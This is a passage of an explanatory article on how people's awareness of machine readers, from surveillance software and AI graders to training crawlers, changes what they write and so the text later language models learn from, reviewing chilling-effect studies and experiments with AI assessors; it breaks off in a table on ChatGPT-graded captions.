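# How awareness of machine readers changes human writing and the text future AI models learn from

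## What is a machine reader, and how could it change what models learn?

A machine reader is any software that processes human writing, whether to monitor it, score it, answer questions from it or train on it. Search engines and spam filters have done this for decades. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have expanded what software can do with a text, and more and more people know that software may process what they write. That knowledge can produce an audience effect, which is a change in a text caused by the writer's belief about who or what will read it. Language models learn from published text, so if enough writers adapt to machine readers, later models may learn from the adapted text.

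In December 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in *Auto-grading decade-old Hacker News discussions with hindsight*, described an experiment that shows how cheap such reading has become. Hacker News is a site, popular with programmers, where people discuss links under account names. Karpathy took every article on its front page for each day of December 2015, 930 in all, and sent each one with its comment thread to GPT 5.1 Thinking, an OpenAI model. He asked the model to look up what had happened since, pick the most prescient and the most wrong comments, and grade individual commenters from A+ to F, in a fixed format so that a program could combine each account's grades. The whole run took about an hour and cost about $58, roughly six cents a thread. A page titled *Hall of Fame* ranks the commenters by average grade and gives the model's reason for each grade. The top account has 25 grades,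 with an average of 3.83, an A-minus.

Karpathy took the experiment as a reminder of his earlier social media post, "Be good, future LLMs are watching" (LLMs are large language models). He argued that people behave online as if they were protected by "security by obscurity", a computer security term for relying on attackers not knowing where to look. Old comments are public, but hardly anyone has had the time to go through them, and that protection disappears once analysis costs almost nothing.

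This is evidence about cost and capability, but not evidence that writers react, because the people who commented in 2015 had no reason to expect a language model to grade them ten years later. Karpathy also reports no comparison with human graders, so the accuracy of the grades is unknown. Accuracy hardly matters for an audience effect, though, since a writer who expects a grade may adapt to an inaccurate grader as readily as to an accurate one.

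### Four machine readers

Writers seldom see the software that processes their text, so their behaviour depends on what they expect it to do.

Some writers expect a monitor, which searches for text that its operator wants to act against. According to The Intercept's *Unions Sue to Stop AI Surveillance Powering Trump's “Catch and Revoke” Deportation* (2025), the US government has repeatedly said that it uses AI and other software to vet every visa holder continuously, though the exact tools remain unknown. The State Department's *Announcement of Expanded Screening and Vetting for Visa Applicants* (2026) extended a review of applicants' online presence to foreign journalists, among others, from October 1, and told them to make all their social media profiles public. Applicants cannot know whether an official or a program will read their profiles, but either way they have something to lose by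 posting and little to gain, so the safest course is to post nothing.

An AI judge's verdict has consequences for the writer, such as a grade, a job or a reputation. Karpathy's grading is a mild case because only reputation is at stake. Because a judge can reward as well as punish, people have a reason to keep writing and to aim for whatever they think scores well.

Answering systems, such as ChatGPT's search feature, retrieve text to respond to questions and may quote or link to it. Many writers want these systems to read their work, because a quotation or link can bring them an audience.

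Finally, the trainer collects text that a model will learn from. It normally sends the writer nothing back, neither a verdict nor a link. Some people object to the unpaid use of their work, some are indifferent, and a few write hoping to influence the model.

Website owners already treat these readers differently. A site can publish a robots.txt file that lists what crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, may take. OpenAI runs one crawler, OAI-SearchBot, to find pages for ChatGPT's search answers and another, GPTBot, to collect text that it may use in training. A site can allow one and block the other. A third program, ChatGPT-User, fetches a page when a user's question requires it, and OpenAI warns that robots.txt rules may not apply to it. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, describes separate permissions for search indexes, live AI answers and training in its documentation,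 *robots.txt setting*.

Few publishers use these permissions so far. IPTC's *robots.txt — Content-Signal*, a tally by a standards body for the news industry, found them on 21 of 502 news sites. The Norwegian newspaper Dagbladet allows search and refuses both AI answers and training. Several others allow search, refuse training and state no preference on AI answers. Those are also the defaults in Cloudflare's managed file, so these publishers may have just switched it on rather than decided separately about each kind of reader.

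In late October 2026, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI announced support for a single robots.txt instruction with which a site can decline AI training by all crawlers at once. Cooper (2026) points out in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* that the proposal is not an official internet standard and offers no equivalent choice for search, while negotiations over live AI answers continue. Compliance with robots.txt is also voluntary, and the file is controlled by whoever runs the site. Someone who comments on Hacker News therefore cannot use it to refuse training, and can only write differently or not write.

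### How a language model is made

A language model uses billions of numbers, called parameters, to predict how a text continues. Developers set the parameters by training the model on text in several stages, and most companies disclose little about what goes into each stage. For *K2-Horizon* (2026), however, the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence released six models along with training data, code and intermediate versions, so outsiders can see where human writing is used in training.

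It comes in first through the training corpus, the text the model learns from. Four of the six models share a corpus of 22 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The team drew on Wikipedia, the question-and-answer site StackExchange, scientific papers, patents, proceedings of the European Parliament and several huge crawls of the web. They also used Hacker News, so the kind of comments that Karpathy's judge graded reach a trainer too. Before training, the team removed duplicates and personal information and scored 7.75 billion web documents with three programs called quality classifiers. Each document's highest score determined its tier, and about one in eight reached the top tier.

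Roughly 10 trillion of the 22 trillion tokens are synthetic, meaning that software, mostly other language models, generated them. Human writing still influenced this text indirectly. For example, to produce programming exercises, the team gave a model snippets of real code as inspiration for each task.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The model predicts the next token of a passage, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make the token that actually followed more probable. Repeating this over trillions of tokens gives the model most of its knowledge and its command of language. The model also learns how often one thing follows another in the text. If people who mention an airline usually go on to complain about it, the model will predict a complaint. The result is a base model, which continues text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, describes base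 models as generally not yet suited to practical applications.

Midtraining applies the same prediction task to a smaller, selected body of text. The largest *K2-Horizon* model was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens in pretraining and about 1.9 trillion in midtraining, where the data leaned towards long documents, reasoning, code and instruction following. The term has no standard definition, but *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) proposed using it for any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically with an intermediate amount of data. Leading models now include such a stage, but according to *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), developers have published little about how they build it. For most commercial models, then, outsiders cannot tell whose writing is used in this second, more concentrated round of training.

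Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant with chosen behaviour. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on another open model, splits it into three steps. In supervised finetuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference tuning uses pairs of answers and shifts the model towards the better one in each pair. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Ordinary public writing plays a small part in post-training. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* notes that the example answers are mostly synthetic. A change in what the public writes would therefore reach a model mainly through pretraining, and to a lesser extent through midtraining.

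### The chain from writer to model and back

Put together, the path from a writer's belief to a changed model and back has five links:

1. Writers believe that a machine will read their text.
2. They change the text or withhold it.
3. The changed text enters a training corpus.
4. The model trained on that corpus differs from the one that the unchanged text would have produced.
5. The model influences writers, and the cycle begins again.

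When models influence writers whose text then trains later models, the result is a feedback loop. Researchers have studied each step separately, but no study has followed the whole loop, and it can fail at any step.

The first link was missing for Hacker News commenters in 2015, because a machine read their comments but they did not expect it to. Conversely, someone who wrongly believes that software is scanning a message may soften it. Belief alone does not establish the second link, though, since a person can know that a trainer will collect a blog post and still write it exactly as before.

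The obstacles at the third link are refusals, filters and dilution. Suppose, for illustration, that adapted writing made up one tenth of the non-synthetic tokens in a corpus like that of *K2-Horizon*. Non-synthetic text accounts for about 12 of the 22 trillion tokens, so adapted writing would be between 5% and 6% of the whole. Much of the rest is material written for other readers, such as patents and parliamentary proceedings. The dilution may be weaker than this estimate suggests, because synthetic text based on human documents can reproduce their features.

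The fourth link is hard to test directly. Researchers would have to compare a real model with one trained on what people would have written if they hadn't known about machine readers, and that text doesn't exist. They have to build both versions of a corpus artificially, usually at a small scale. Even a clear difference between two base models might shrink or disappear in post-training.

As for the fifth, a model can influence writers either as a reader whose preferences they try to meet or as an assistant that drafts and edits their sentences. AI-assisted writing, meaning text that a person produced with a language model's help, may become more uniform even if its author never thinks about machine readers, so uniform text alone is weak evidence for the first two links.

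### Silence, substance and style

Writers can adapt to a machine reader by saying nothing, changing what they say, or changing how they say it.

When some people stop posting because they fear being watched, the mix of people who write changes. The United Automobile Workers is one of three unions suing the US government over its surveillance of visa holders' social media. In a survey of the union's members, 770 participants had heard of the surveillance. Of these, 61% said they had changed their behaviour, and among noncitizens the figure was 84%, The Intercept reported. Some members stopped posting, deleted posts or deleted entire accounts, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that represents the unions. This would be a chilling effect, in which people hold back lawful speech because they expect someone to watch or punish them. However, the numbers are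 self-reports collected by a party to the lawsuit, and "changed their behaviour" covers more than silence. In October 2026 a federal court refused to dismiss the suit but did not make a final decision, as Femia (2026) reports in *Our Lawsuit Against the Trump Administration's Social Media Surveillance Moves Forward*.

Awareness of a machine reader could change the substance of what people write. One comment in the *Hall of Fame* earned an A+ partly because it declined to treat two programming languages, Go and Rust, as rivals. A commenter who wanted such grades might write that each language has its uses instead of boldly predicting that one would win. This hypothetical commenter would still post, but would express a different opinion.

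A change of style leaves the content the same. For example, the owner of a repair shop might rewrite a page of advice as questions with short answers so that an answering system can quote it more easily. Models' stylistic habits can also spread through a corpus. *K2-Horizon* reports that when a model wrote programming exercises, 73% of them ended with "Good luck!", often followed by a rocket emoji. The team deleted the sign-off. Developers can usually remove a verbal habit once they notice it, but cleaning the data can't recover a post that its author never published.

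The three changes can look alike in a finished corpus. In a group of 100 people who write about a government policy, 40 might be critics and 60 supporters. If half the critics stop posting, 80 writers remain and the critical share falls from 40% to 25%, although nobody has changed their mind and the remaining texts are unchanged. The share also falls to 25% if everyone keeps posting but 15 of the critics switch to praise. In both cases, a model trained on the corpus would learn from a smaller share of criticism. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher has to follow the same people over time and count those who stop posting.

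## Do people say less when they think they are being watched?

Lawyers worried about self-censorship long before machines could read text. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the US Supreme Court rejected an Alabama libel rule that required critics of officials to guarantee the truth of every factual claim. Justice William Brennan reasoned that such a rule would lead people to hold back even true criticism, for fear that they couldn't prove it in court or afford to try. Research on chilling effects grew out of this legal debate, so most of it is about being watched by a state. This research bears on the first two links of the chain, from the belief that someone or something is reading to a change in what people write.

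### Fear and conformity

The standard explanation of a chilling effect is fear. *Understanding Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2022) traces this explanation to a 1978 article by Frederick Schauer. People weigh what they want to say against the risk of punishment, and because they can't be sure how a court will apply a vague law, they avoid saying even things that may be legal. Privacy scholar Daniel Solove later extended the account to surveillance, where people may worry more about exposure or a bad reputation with the authorities than about prosecution.

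Penney thinks that fear explains too little. He argues that people who are unsure how to behave follow whatever social norm seems to apply. Sometimes they say nothing, but "most often", in his view, they speak and act in a more conforming way. Kaminski and Witnov (2015) had made a similar claim in *The Conforming Effect*, drawing on social psychology. They added that people under surveillance may adjust to what they take to be the group's norms without noticing.

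If people who think they are being watched change their writing out of fear, they should go quiet on topics that carry a penalty, and those with the most to lose should go quietest. Their writing about football or cooking should stay the same. If they change it to conform, they should keep writing, but their texts should drift towards whatever they take to be the accepted view, even on topics that no law touches. Penney notes that where polarising or abusive posts are the norm, pressure to conform can produce more of them. Two hostile groups could then each become more uniform while moving further apart.

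The explanations overlap in one respect. Penney keeps part of deterrence theory and expects a larger effect the more personal the threat is.

### Reading and searching after the Snowden leaks

In June 2013, newspapers began to publish documents that Edward Snowden had leaked about surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA), including a programme called PRISM. The NSA used software to do much of the reading. A later lawsuit by the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, alleged that the agency searched nearly all international text-based communications for tens of thousands of terms. The leaks gave researchers a specific date on which millions of people learned that someone might be watching them, which researchers rarely have.

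In *Chilling Effects*, Penney (2016) used that date to study visits to Wikipedia. To find articles that a nervous reader might avoid, he used the terrorism category of a keyword list that the US Department of Homeland Security uses to monitor social media. The category includes "dirty bomb", "suicide attack" and "nuclear enrichment". He found 48 matching articles, which drew more than 81 million views between January 2012 and August 2014.

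As a check on the choice of topics, 415 people recruited online rated them. One question asked how likely they would be to avoid a topic if they knew the government was monitoring online activity. The average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 to 5. Penney reads this as a sign of avoidance, but it is below the midpoint, so the typical rater did not expect to avoid the topics.

His method, an interrupted time series, fits one line to the months before an event and another to the months after it:

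views in month *t* = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × *t* + *b*₂ × (0 before the leaks, 1 after) + *b*₃ × (months since the leaks) + error

Here *b*₁ is the trend in views before the leaks. A negative *b*₂ means that views dropped suddenly, and a negative *b*₃ means that the slope of the trend became lower afterwards, as we would expect if the effect lasted.

Average monthly views of the 48 articles fell 19%, from about 2.78 million before June 2013 to 2.25 million afterward. The regression estimated a sudden drop of 995,085 views, about a third of the previous month's total, but showed no significant change in the trend. Penney then removed the article on Hamas. Wars in Gaza had drawn many readers to it in November 2012 and again in July 2014, when it had 1.2 million views. Without it, the sudden drop was smaller, at about 24%, but the trend reversed after June 2013, from a gain of 41,421 views a month to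 a loss of 26,092.

The evidence for a lasting effect therefore depends on leaving out one article. Penney followed standard advice on extreme values and published both results, so the choice was not improper. Still, very large numbers of people looked up the article, which was about a militant group, a year after the leaks. Penney suggests that their curiosity may have outweighed their worry, or that the wars attracted unusual visitors who worried less to begin with.

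He also compared the terrorism articles with pages that should not alarm anyone. Some were about security agencies or infrastructure such as bridges, topics taken from other parts of the same government list. Others were the most popular pages on the site.

| Articles | Number | Change in June 2013 | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorism, full set | 48 | −34% | Yes |
| Terrorism, without Hamas | 47 | −24% | Yes |
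| Terrorism, most privacy-sensitive | 30 | −26% | Yes |
| Domestic security agencies | 23 | −19% | No |
| Infrastructure | 34 | −2% | No |
| Most popular pages | 26 | Some decline | No |
| All of English Wikipedia | | −15% | Yes |

The last row matters most because it means that much of the fall had nothing to do with terrorism. Penney subtracts the 15% and attributes the remaining ten points or so to surveillance. That subtraction is rough, since traffic to the infrastructure pages hardly changed in the same month. The equation also has no term for the season, so an ordinary summer lull could account for part of the drop. After a correction for the tendency of neighbouring months to resemble each other, the figures are 7% for the security agencies and 25% for the most sensitive terrorism pages, a much clearer contrast than the uncorrected 19% and 26%.

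Some readers probably avoided these pages. The number is uncertain because the data count views rather than people and cannot show who read the same material elsewhere. The data also cannot show whether the effect lasted beyond August 2014.

The study built on earlier work by the economist Catherine Tucker and the privacy advocate Alex Marthews. In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, Marthews and Tucker (2014) tracked 282 search terms in eleven countries before and after the leaks. Independent raters had judged how sensitive each term was, for example whether searching for it might get someone into trouble with the government. Marthews and Tucker found an effect, which in a 2015 version of the paper was a 5% fall in searches for privacy-sensitive terms, according to Penney. They had thought it "very possible that we would see no effect", Vice reported.

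Some news reports took this to mean that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words. *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014), a post on the statistics blog StatsChat, called that "a wild exaggeration" of a small but definite change, which appeared in the United States but not in other countries. The data came from Google Trends, which reports a term's share of all searches on a scale from 0 to 100 rather than raw counts, so a term's share can fall because people search more for other things. Marthews and Tucker compared the sensitive terms with popular ones to allow for this, but neither they nor Penney had a comparison group that the news had not reached.

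Neither study measured writing. Someone who decides not to open an article on dirty bombs doesn't remove any text from a training corpus. People who read less about a subject may also write less about it, but these data can't show whether they do.

### From reading to writing

Penney reports that in a survey published by the writers' association PEN America in November 2013, 28% of writers said they had "curtailed or avoided" certain online activities for fear of surveillance. The figure does not separate those who wrote less from those who only used the internet differently. He also cites a 2014 Pew Research Center survey in which 86% of respondents were willing to discuss the NSA revelations in person, but only 42% of Facebook and Twitter users were willing to post about them. Fear of the NSA may not be the reason, since a post also reaches colleagues and relatives. Either way, web crawlers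 cannot collect the in-person conversations that people preferred.

*Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online* (Penney, 2017) compared the same people's answers about several hypothetical threats. In March 2014, 1,212 people recruited through a crowdsourcing service read scenarios and said how each would affect what they did online. The scenarios were a vague law against online harassment, surveillance by the government or a company, a legal notice addressed to them personally, and news that a friend had received such a notice.

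Of the respondents, 75% said they would be less likely to speak or write about certain topics online after receiving a personal legal notice, compared with 62% under government surveillance and 39% under the harassment law. That order fits Penney's expectation that personal threats have the largest effect. Some people also said they would hold back after a friend received a notice, which suggests that a threat can affect people other than its target. Younger people and women were more likely to be deterred. However, the harassment law seemed to make some women more willing to share things online, so a law that deters some people from speaking may also protect others.

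These are predictions by people who faced no threat. The survey is more useful for ranking threats than for estimating how many fewer posts people would write.

Hong Kong offers a record of what people did. On June 30, 2020, China imposed a national security law there that punishes "secession" and "subversion" in broad terms, and the police arrested at least 100 people under it within six months. Wang and Mayer (2022), in *Self-Censorship Under Law*, took tweets that archives had captured in 2019 and checked in 2022 whether they were still online. Among accounts that were still public, Hong Kong users had deleted 34.1% of their tweets, compared with 15.0% in a random sample of users from anywhere. That is about 2.3 times the rate. (Wang and Mayer write "over 247% more likely", which their own figures do not support.)

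The comparison with other cities is less dramatic. Users in Taipei had deleted 33.9%, in New York 28.6% and in Tokyo 27.9%. Wang and Mayer point out that the law also covers speech outside Hong Kong, so Taiwanese people who may travel to China have reason to be careful. That can hardly explain New York's figure, and the random sample seems to have been unusual in some way unrelated to the law. A more telling count also includes tweets that vanished because their owners had locked or deleted whole accounts. By that count, 56% of Hong Kong's tweets were gone, against 45% to 48% everywhere else. Even this gap includes anything people deleted before the law existed.

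Wang and Mayer also collected some 7 million tweets posted by 1,500 Hong Kong users from 2019 to mid-2022, and searched them for words that Chinese chat apps censor for political reasons. The share of tweets containing these words rose until the law came in, then fell steadily and did not recover. Tweets about games, music, food and travel held steady over the same period, as we would expect if fear kept people from writing only about dangerous topics.

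The mass protests of 2019 had pushed political talk unusually high, so some decline would have followed anyway. But the sample contains only tweets that were still visible in August 2022. If people had already deleted their riskiest posts from the protest period, the true decline was steeper than the measured one.

Something similar happened in Turkey after the failed coup of July 2016, when the government arrested thousands of people, many of them over social media posts. Turkish users then deleted old tweets in large numbers and posted significantly less on certain sensitive subjects, according to Wang and Mayer's summary of work by Rima Tanash and colleagues (2017). Coincidence is less likely because users in both countries deleted old posts and avoided writing new ones. A chilling effect can therefore also remove text written before the threat, unless a crawler has already copied it.

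Self-censorship seems to be routine in mainland China. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2022) surveyed users of Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter, for *How We Express Ourselves Freely*, and 90.4% of 523 respondents said they had censored themselves. That percentage is not a reliable estimate for Weibo's users in general. The researchers distributed the survey through social media and personal contacts, and 80% of respondents were women and 70% were aged 18 to 24. One of the two screening questions was whether someone had practised self-censorship. The researchers also defined self-censorship broadly enough to include any examination of one's own words before posting.

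When asked why they held back, 61% of respondents said they wanted to avoid having their account suspended, and 48% wanted to avoid a police summons. They held back most on current events and the pandemic, and least on humour and video games. A Chinese survey platform shut down the questionnaire itself as politically sensitive, and Weibo suspended the accounts of two of the researchers for sharing it.

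### How silence can come before punishment

Most people in these studies had suffered no penalty when they changed their behaviour. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest, 2025) models mathematically how that happens. Each person in the model has a level of dissent they would like to express, *δ*, between 0 and 1, and chooses a level they actually express, *a*. An authority tolerates dissent up to a limit, *τ*, and punishes any dissent it notices above that limit with severity *ψ*. It notices an act with probability *ν* + (1 − *ν*)*a*, where *ν* is the strength of its surveillance, so it is more likely to notice louder dissent.

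Each person picks the *a* that gives the highest value of

*β*(1 − *δ* + *a*) − expected punishment

where *β* is boldness, meaning how much the person cares about speaking their mind relative to staying safe. The first part grows as people come closer to saying what they want. If every offence carries the same penalty, only two choices make sense: say everything, or cut back exactly to the limit.

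To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose the limit is 0.2, the severity is 1 and the surveillance is 0.5, and a person with boldness 2 would like to dissent at 0.65. Speaking in full is worth 1.175 and cutting back is worth 1.1, so they speak. If surveillance rises to 0.9, speaking in full is worth only 1.035 while cutting back is still worth 1.1, so the person cuts back to 0.2. The authority has punished nobody and the law is the same. Only the chance of being noticed has changed, and cheap machine reading increases that chance.

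Who says less depends on how the punishment works. With a flat penalty, people with moderate grievances cut back, while the angriest may speak in full because complying would mean holding back too much. If the penalty grows with the offence and surveillance is imperfect, mild dissenters can end up speaking in full because they risk little, while strong ones tone themselves down.

In the extreme case, an authority tolerates no dissent, sees everything and threatens punishment too severe for anyone to risk. Everyone complies, so it never has to punish anyone. A country with few prosecutions for speech may therefore have either a tolerant government or a frightened population, and we can't tell which from the number of prosecutions alone.

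Daymude and colleagues also simulated an authority that starts out moderate and adjusts its policy in small steps, keeping each change that reduces the combined burden of dissent and punishment. In one run with 100,000 simulated people, it first allowed everything, because punishing nearly everyone was too great a burden. Then it gradually lowered the limit on dissent while increasing surveillance and the severity of punishment. Most people dissented a little less at each step. The bold held out for a while, which led to a burst of punishments, but eventually dissent almost disappeared. In populations with moderate grievances and enough boldness, the authority almost never managed to suppress dissent this way and ended up tolerating it.

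The model shows that silence can be a reasonable response even without punishment, but not how common that response is. Daymude and colleagues use the Wikipedia and Hong Kong findings as illustrations and did not fit the model to either. They also reduce dissent to a single number and explore the influence of other people's opinions only in preliminary simulations. The model is useful here because it accounts for belief. Its results still hold if people only guess at the authority's settings, so surveillance works to the extent that people think it is there.

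### Reasons for doubt

A chilling effect is the difference between what people said and what they would have said otherwise. Nobody can observe the latter, which gives sceptics a good argument. Solove, who believes in chilling effects, conceded that if courts accepted people's word that they had held back, anyone could establish a chilling effect by claiming one. Schauer himself called the behavioural assumptions of his theory "most likely unprovable", and in 2013 the legal scholar Leslie Kendrick found their empirical basis "flimsy", as Penney recounts.

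The Supreme Court has been no more receptive. In 1972 it held that a "subjective 'chill'" did not entitle people to challenge the army's collection of data on civilians. In February 2013, four months before the Snowden leaks, it dismissed a challenge to NSA surveillance as "too speculative". But the judges were deciding who may sue, and a plaintiff must show a specific harm. Surveillance could cause a small shift in behavior across millions of readers without giving any of them grounds to sue.

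Evidence that people get used to surveillance is a more direct challenge. Sören Preibusch examined searches on Microsoft's Bing and the use of Tor, a browser that hides its users' identity, after the same leaks. People changed their behaviour at first, but the changes "faded quickly". His data ran only to January 2014, and Bing's users may not be typical. Still, his result and Penney's can't both describe how people in general reacted. Penney's longer-lasting decline also depends on leaving out the Hamas article, so the 2013 leaks are weak evidence for a permanent effect.

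Hong Kong is stronger evidence that the effect lasts, because political tweets were still declining two years after the law. Fear would explain the difference, since hardly anyone heard of a person being punished for reading Wikipedia, while arrests in Hong Kong kept reminding people of the threat. If so, awareness of a machine reader would wear off unless people kept seeing consequences.

### When the watcher is an AI

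Several of these cases involved software. The NSA searched for terms, and Weibo users write with automatic filters in mind. Penney lists research on programs that find suspected copyright violations and send legal notices, and reports chilling effects there too. But none of these researchers varied whether people expected a program or a person to read their words.

The survey of United Automobile Workers members is closer to a case of modern AI monitoring, since the US government says it uses AI in vetting visa holders. Noncitizens, who could lose a visa, reported changes in behaviour more often than members overall, as we would expect if fear were the cause. The survey doesn't show how much the AI contributed, because a visa officer reading the same posts by hand would be just as dangerous to anyone whose profile he opened.

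In this model, AI could increase self-censorship even if the penalty stays the same. If people believe that a program reads every profile, their estimate of *ν* goes up, and people with modest things to say begin to hold back as well. A government may want them to believe it. Daymude and colleagues quote a message in which China's internet regulator told users that "the cyber police are right by your side". They also predict more self-censorship in Russia than in China, other things being equal, because Russia's newer filtering equipment inspects traffic more closely. None of the work they cite tests this prediction.

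People may also consider a program easier to fool than an officer. Weibo users told Chen and colleagues that they try to fool filters with homophones, initials in place of words, text turned into images and then rotated, and harmless posts with the real message in the comments. They rated satire, initials and homophones as the most effective. These writers changed their style because they knew a machine was reading, but they still expressed their opinions, in a form that a filter would miss and an AI trainer's software might miss too.

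In a clean test, researchers would give all writers the same sensitive subject and the same possible penalty, then tell half that an official will read the text and half that an AI will. Experiments with AI evaluators make similar comparisons, but usually with a grade or a job at stake.

### Less speech or more similar speech?

The evidence that surveillance silences some people is fairly strong where the threat is severe and visible, as in Hong Kong and Turkey, but weaker where people only read about surveillance in the news. This literature provides much less evidence about homogenization because page views, deleted tweets and answers on a five-point scale all measure how much people read or said. Finding out whether texts became more alike requires comparing the texts.

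Wang and Mayer found that political tweets in Hong Kong became rarer while tweets about music did not, which narrowed the range of topics. But they did not analyse the opinions in the remaining political tweets, so it is unclear whether government critics left the conversation or everyone discussed politics less. These two changes would have very different effects on what a model learned about opinion in Hong Kong.

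*Conformity and Silence* (Morales and Samahita, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on opinions, though it involves neither a government nor software. It reports online experiments in the United States in 2021 and 2023, in which people gave their views on gender and race and said whether they would publish them online. Participants with progressive views were more willing to publish, and participants who knew their answers might be published expressed less conservative views. The same social pressure therefore affected both who spoke and what they said, and both effects would make a collection of published opinions more progressive than the views people actually hold. This shift in the average does not by itself show that opinions became less varied.

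In an earlier experiment, Yoan Hermstrüwer and Stephan Dickert (2013) exposed participants to the risk that embarrassing behaviour would become public online. According to Penney's summary, this did not reduce the range of participants' behaviour, and Hermstrüwer and Dickert concluded that fears of a conforming effect were overstated. They acknowledged that the people who accepted the exposure may have been those already inclined to conform. They also studied behaviour rather than writing, so the result is only weak evidence against Penney's theory.

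Even a clear finding that watched texts are more alike would not show why. In the model of Daymude and colleagues, nobody imitates anybody, yet under a flat penalty everyone who self-censors ends up at exactly the same point, the limit of what the authority tolerates, so fear alone can produce sameness. Being watched can also make writing more varied, as on Weibo, where writers trying to get past a filter keep inventing new ways to say the same thing. Penney's claim that conforming speech is the most common result of surveillance may be right, but the main studies of reading, searching and posting did not measure conformity.

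## Do people write differently when an AI will judge the result?

Unlike the surveillance studies, experiments with AI judges can isolate people's reaction to a machine. Researchers give everyone the same task and reward, then tell some participants, chosen at random, that an AI will evaluate their work and tell the rest that a human will. This tests the second link of the chain, whether people's beliefs about who will read their text change what they write. Participants mostly produced questionnaire answers, captions and short essays for the researchers, so the results don't show whether changed text would reach a training corpus.

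### Looking analytical for an AI

The largest set of experiments is about how people describe themselves. Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025), in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, reported twelve studies with 13,342 participants, most of them from Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. In one study, 513 people imagined applying to a fictitious college. Half learned that an AI would assess how they approached an unspecified task, and the other half that a person would. Participants rated their agreement, from 1 to 7, with five statements about working analytically, such as "I would figure things out logically", and five about working intuitively, such as "I would go by what felt good to me".

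Those who expected an AI averaged 6.00 on the analytical statements, compared with 5.59 for those who expected a person. On the intuitive statements, they averaged 4.20, compared with 4.82. The differences are 0.44 and 0.43 standard deviations, a usual measure of how widely individual answers vary. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who expected an AI would have the higher analytical score about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

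Four repetitions with slightly different wording and settings found effects between 0.22 and 0.72 standard deviations. The effect was 0.30 in a sample that matched the US population in age, gender and ethnicity. Goergen and colleagues also tested whether the effect depended on people's knowledge of AI, their attitudes to it, how often they used it or their personality. None of these made a statistically significant difference, but age did, with a stronger effect among younger people.

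A further study included people who described themselves without any assessment. They averaged 5.42 on the analytical scale, while people who expected a human assessor averaged 5.60 and people who expected an AI averaged 5.85. People claimed to be more analytical when they expected either assessor, but the increase was more than twice as large with the AI.

Participants in this study answered twice, at least four days apart, and some faced a different assessor the second time. Goergen and colleagues imagined an employer who wants candidates with an analytical score above 6. Under that rule, 27% of participants would have been selected only if an AI assessed them. But the researchers chose the cut-off themselves, and it is close to the average score under AI assessment, so a small change in the answers moves many people across it. Some people near the cut-off would also cross it just by answering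 the same questions on two different days. Other cut-offs gave similar patterns, but the 27% figure illustrates what could happen and does not measure real hiring.

The effect was smaller when people had something to gain. Goergen and colleagues asked 1,789 people to rank four analytical and four intuitive attributes by how well each described them. The ranking would decide who could join a pool of research participants. The positions of the four analytical attributes add up to 10 if they all come first, 26 if they all come last and 18 if the two kinds are evenly mixed. The median total was 18 among people who expected a person to judge the ranking and 16 among those who expected an algorithm. People therefore ranked analytical attributes higher when they expected an algorithm, by about 0.2 standard deviations.

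A pilot study on Upwork, a site for hiring freelancers, found something similar among 278 applicants for a real event-planning job. Applicants rated themselves as more analytical for an AI assessor than for a human recruiter, averaging 4.41 and 4.02 on a scale from 1 (intuitive) to 7 (analytical). But the question asked them to describe themselves "to convince" the assessor, which encouraged them to tailor their answers, and the researchers could not guarantee random assignment on the site.

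In all of these studies, the researchers supplied the scale or the list of attributes. An applicant writing a cover letter has to decide what to emphasise, and might never think about analysis or intuition.

### Changing what people believe about the AI

Goergen and colleagues attribute the effect to a belief that AI values analysis more than intuition. In the college study, participants rated how much the assessor would emphasise analytical qualities, giving the AI an average of 5.79 and the person 4.19. This belief statistically accounted for about three quarters of the difference in analytical answers and more than half of the difference in intuitive ones. But participants rated the assessor and described themselves in the same questionnaire, so the correlation can't establish that the belief changed their self-descriptions.

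Two further experiments tried to change this belief. In the first, 2,321 people did the ranking task. Before starting, some of those who expected an algorithm to judge them had to write down why they might be wrong about what it was good at. Their median score was 20, the same as for people who expected a human judge, compared with 18 for people who expected an algorithm but didn't do the exercise.

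In the second experiment, one group was told that it was a "misjudgment" to think an algorithm can't process emotions and intuition, and was asked for a reason why it might be able to focus on them. This group scored 21, which is less analytical than the 20 scored by people who expected a human judge. The ordinary algorithm group scored 19. Both algorithm groups expected the same judge, but they described themselves differently when they had different ideas of what it would focus on.

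This is better evidence for the belief than the correlation is, but it has two weaknesses. First, the writing exercise made many people drop out. In the first experiment, 196 people left the group that had to do it, compared with 27 and 28 in the other two groups, and those who stayed may have been unusual. Second, participants may have taken the exercise as a hint about how to answer. When the researchers tested the first exercise separately, it closed only about half of the gap in beliefs between the algorithm and human groups, yet in the main experiment it removed the whole difference in rankings.

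Some employers say that an AI screens candidates and a person makes the final decision. Goergen and colleagues also tested this arrangement, and the median was 19, compared with 18 for an AI alone and 20 for a person alone. The promise of human review weakened the effect but didn't remove it.

### Captions for ChatGPT

*When an AI Judges Your Work* (Almog, Lippman and Martin, 2026) found that people's prose also changed when they expected an AI to grade it. The researchers paid 208 people to caption 20 photographs each, such as one of a vendor squeezing oranges, in 150 to 400 characters. The instructions told 105 participants that ChatGPT would grade their captions and the other 103 that a graduate student would. Both groups knew they would be graded on how interesting, effortful and accurate their captions were. A caption that ranked in the top 30% for its image earned a dollar. Both groups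 received the same share of bonuses, so participants had no reason to try less hard if they thought their evaluator was more lenient.

Whichever evaluator the writer expected, ChatGPT and three graduate students graded every caption.

| | Writers who expected ChatGPT | Writers who expected a person |
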